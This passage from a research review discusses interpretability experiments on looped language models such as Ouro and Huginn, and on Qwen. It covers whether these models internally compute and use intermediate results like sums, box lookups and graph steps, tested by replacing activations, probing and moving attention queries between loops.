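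Compared with random directions alone, repeatedly replacing a + b had an effect of 3.9 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 5.1). Merin's rule required an effect of at least 10 points to call a value used, and an interval entirely below 2 points to call it unused. The result meets neither condition, so whether a + b is used remains unresolved.

The 4 percent may not reflect real use of a + b. In some pairs, both problems had the same answer because a different c made up for the different a + b. If Ouro used a + b, replacing it in these pairs should still have produced a new digit, but the effect was small enough for a + b to count as unused. Some of the 4 percent may therefore come from traces of the answer in the replaced directions. Copied digits may also have contributed, because Merin ran these tests before starting to project out copies.

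The test could still have missed a real effect. Merin checked its sensitivity in the small transformers by adding noise to the data used to find the directions, until the signal was as faint as Ouro's. Replacement still changed the answer in 44 to 98 percent of pairs. But the noise affected only the measurement, and the models still encoded the value strongly. Nobody has shown that the test can detect a value that the model encodes faintly. Ouro might also use a + b at a token that Merin did not test, or encode it in other directions.

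Ouro would most naturally store a running total at the end of the sentence that gives b, before it reads c. The operation test was inconclusive there. Replacing the whole state at every token after b, up to the end of that sentence, changed the answer in only 0.1 percent of pairs, while replacing it at the token of b itself changed the answer in 91 percent. Ouro therefore seems to get b directly from its token in the story, not from a total stored at the end of the sentence.

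All of this evidence comes from one independent researcher, one looped model and one kind of two-step problem. Merin set the rules for most of the studies before running them, published the code and reported the failed tests too, which makes the results easier to trust despite their narrow margins. But Merin validated the operation test in Qwen and Mistral, not in a looped model, and the test's positive result in Ouro depends on the very small lead in the giving stories. Another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on that result. Applying the protocol to Huginn would require simpler problems, because the replacement tests start from problems that the model gets right, and Huginn answers few GSM8K problems correctly without writing out its steps.

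### Sub-answers in ordinary models

Merin also used the protocol to re-examine a claim about ordinary language models. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave nine models problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, and concluded that the models compute the sub-answer, B = 5, only while writing out their reasoning. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe read the sub-answer with at most 50.5 percent accuracy before the written steps and 100 percent during them, and patching states from the problem statement barely affected the answer. Merin's version of the probe reached 64 percent before the written steps, but the operation test was inconclusive there. Merin got a clearer result by making the model answer directly and replacing the whole state at all five tokens between the equation for B and the token just before the answer. The pairs were chosen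 so that a stored sub-answer would produce a specific new answer. That answer appeared in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of pairs, compared with 88 to 90 percent when Merin replaced an input number at its own token. The model therefore does not seem to carry forward the sub-answer by itself, which agrees with Kudo and colleagues. In pairs whose answers differed, the same replacement gave the partner's answer 8 percent of the time, so the model may weakly carry the final answer, or something close to it, at an earlier token.

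### Moving a later loop's query into an earlier one

Researchers have found stronger causal effects in Ouro when the task is to combine facts. In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) gave Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B short descriptions of four people, four boxes and four colours, with lines such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue". Questions such as "What color is in Bob's box?" require the model to find the box and then its colour. After one loop, both models could answer nearly every question about a single fact, but on two-fact questions the 1.4B model was right only 58 percent of the time and the 2.6B model 65 percent. After three loops, their accuracy on two-fact questions rose to 94 and 99.5 percent.

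Mu and Wang moved attention queries between loops to find out what the later loops contribute. A token's query is compared with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how strongly it attends to each one. Every loop uses the same weights, so a query from loop 3 can be used in the same layer of loop 1. They replaced all of the last prompt token's queries in loop 1 with those from loop 3 and left everything at earlier tokens unchanged.

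Each model got some questions wrong after loop 1 but right after loop 3. Moving the loop-3 queries corrected 90 percent of these in the smaller model and 97 percent in the larger one. Queries from a different question corrected 24 and 21 percent, about the same as guessing among four colours. Moving the loop-3 keys and values of the two relevant facts, instead of the queries, corrected 26 and 33 percent.

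Mu and Wang also tested whether the queries already contain the answer, by exchanging them between descriptions in which the same person had different boxes. Suppose a query is moved from a description where Bob has box D to one where he has box A. If the query contains the answer, the model should name the colour of box D in the original description. If it identifies the box to look up, the model should name the colour of box D in the new description. In loop 1, the models gave the colour that fits a box lookup 45 and 48 percent of the time, and the colour from the original description 13 and 8 percent of the time.

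This is good evidence that a later loop can use the result of an intermediate step, in this case which box to look in. It is not the whole explanation, because 35 percent of the larger model's answers instead followed the position of a line in the description. The experiment also does not show where Ouro works out which box to look in. In the smaller model, the transfer changed which of the four colours ranked highest but did not make loop 1 write a colour. With questions in natural text, the transfer helped less in the larger model and not at all in the smaller one, and exchanging queries did not redirect the answer to the other intermediate fact.

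### A staircase of intermediate results

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which every intermediate result is known. The model receives the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, along with a starting node, and must name the node a given number of steps ahead. They trained small looped models from scratch, scored them only on the output after the final iteration, and never supervised the intermediate nodes.

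In a model that ran four layers eight times, probes detected the nodes along the route one after another, a few layers apart. Sesodia and colleagues call this pattern a staircase. On a four-step problem, probes of an ordinary 32-layer model that also solved the task detected no node beyond the start in the first 25 layers. All three intermediate nodes and the answer then became detectable between layers 26 and 30. The looped models' pace along the route depended on how many iterations they had, so one iteration did not always correspond to one step.

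They then stopped the loop partway, replaced the states at the answer position with those from a prompt with the same links but a different starting node, and ran the remaining iterations. They conclude from this patching that the model uses the staircase to reach its answer. Replacing the whole state could also carry over the other prompt's starting node, so they repeated the test with prompts that shared a starting node but had different links.

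These models were trained on a single task made up entirely of repeated steps, and they did not receive the input again on each pass. Huginn does receive the input again on each pass, which affects where an intervention can work.

### When an intervention can work in Huginn

Wang and Reid found that changing a concept in Huginn affected the result only within about two iterations of where they measured it. Changing the concept only in the last such iterations worked exactly as well as changing it throughout the loop. Any test that replaces an intermediate value in Huginn should therefore keep replacing it until the end of the loop.

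Wang and Reid also found that when they redirected a concept Huginn had computed itself, the concept appeared in the model's output 98 percent of the time. When they inserted a concept from outside, it appeared in none of 97 attempts, although Ouro could output inserted concepts. So even if an inserted number never appears in Huginn's output, the model may still use numbers it has computed. In another test, removing a single direction had no effect but removing ten did, so even a well-timed intervention can miss a value spread over several directions.
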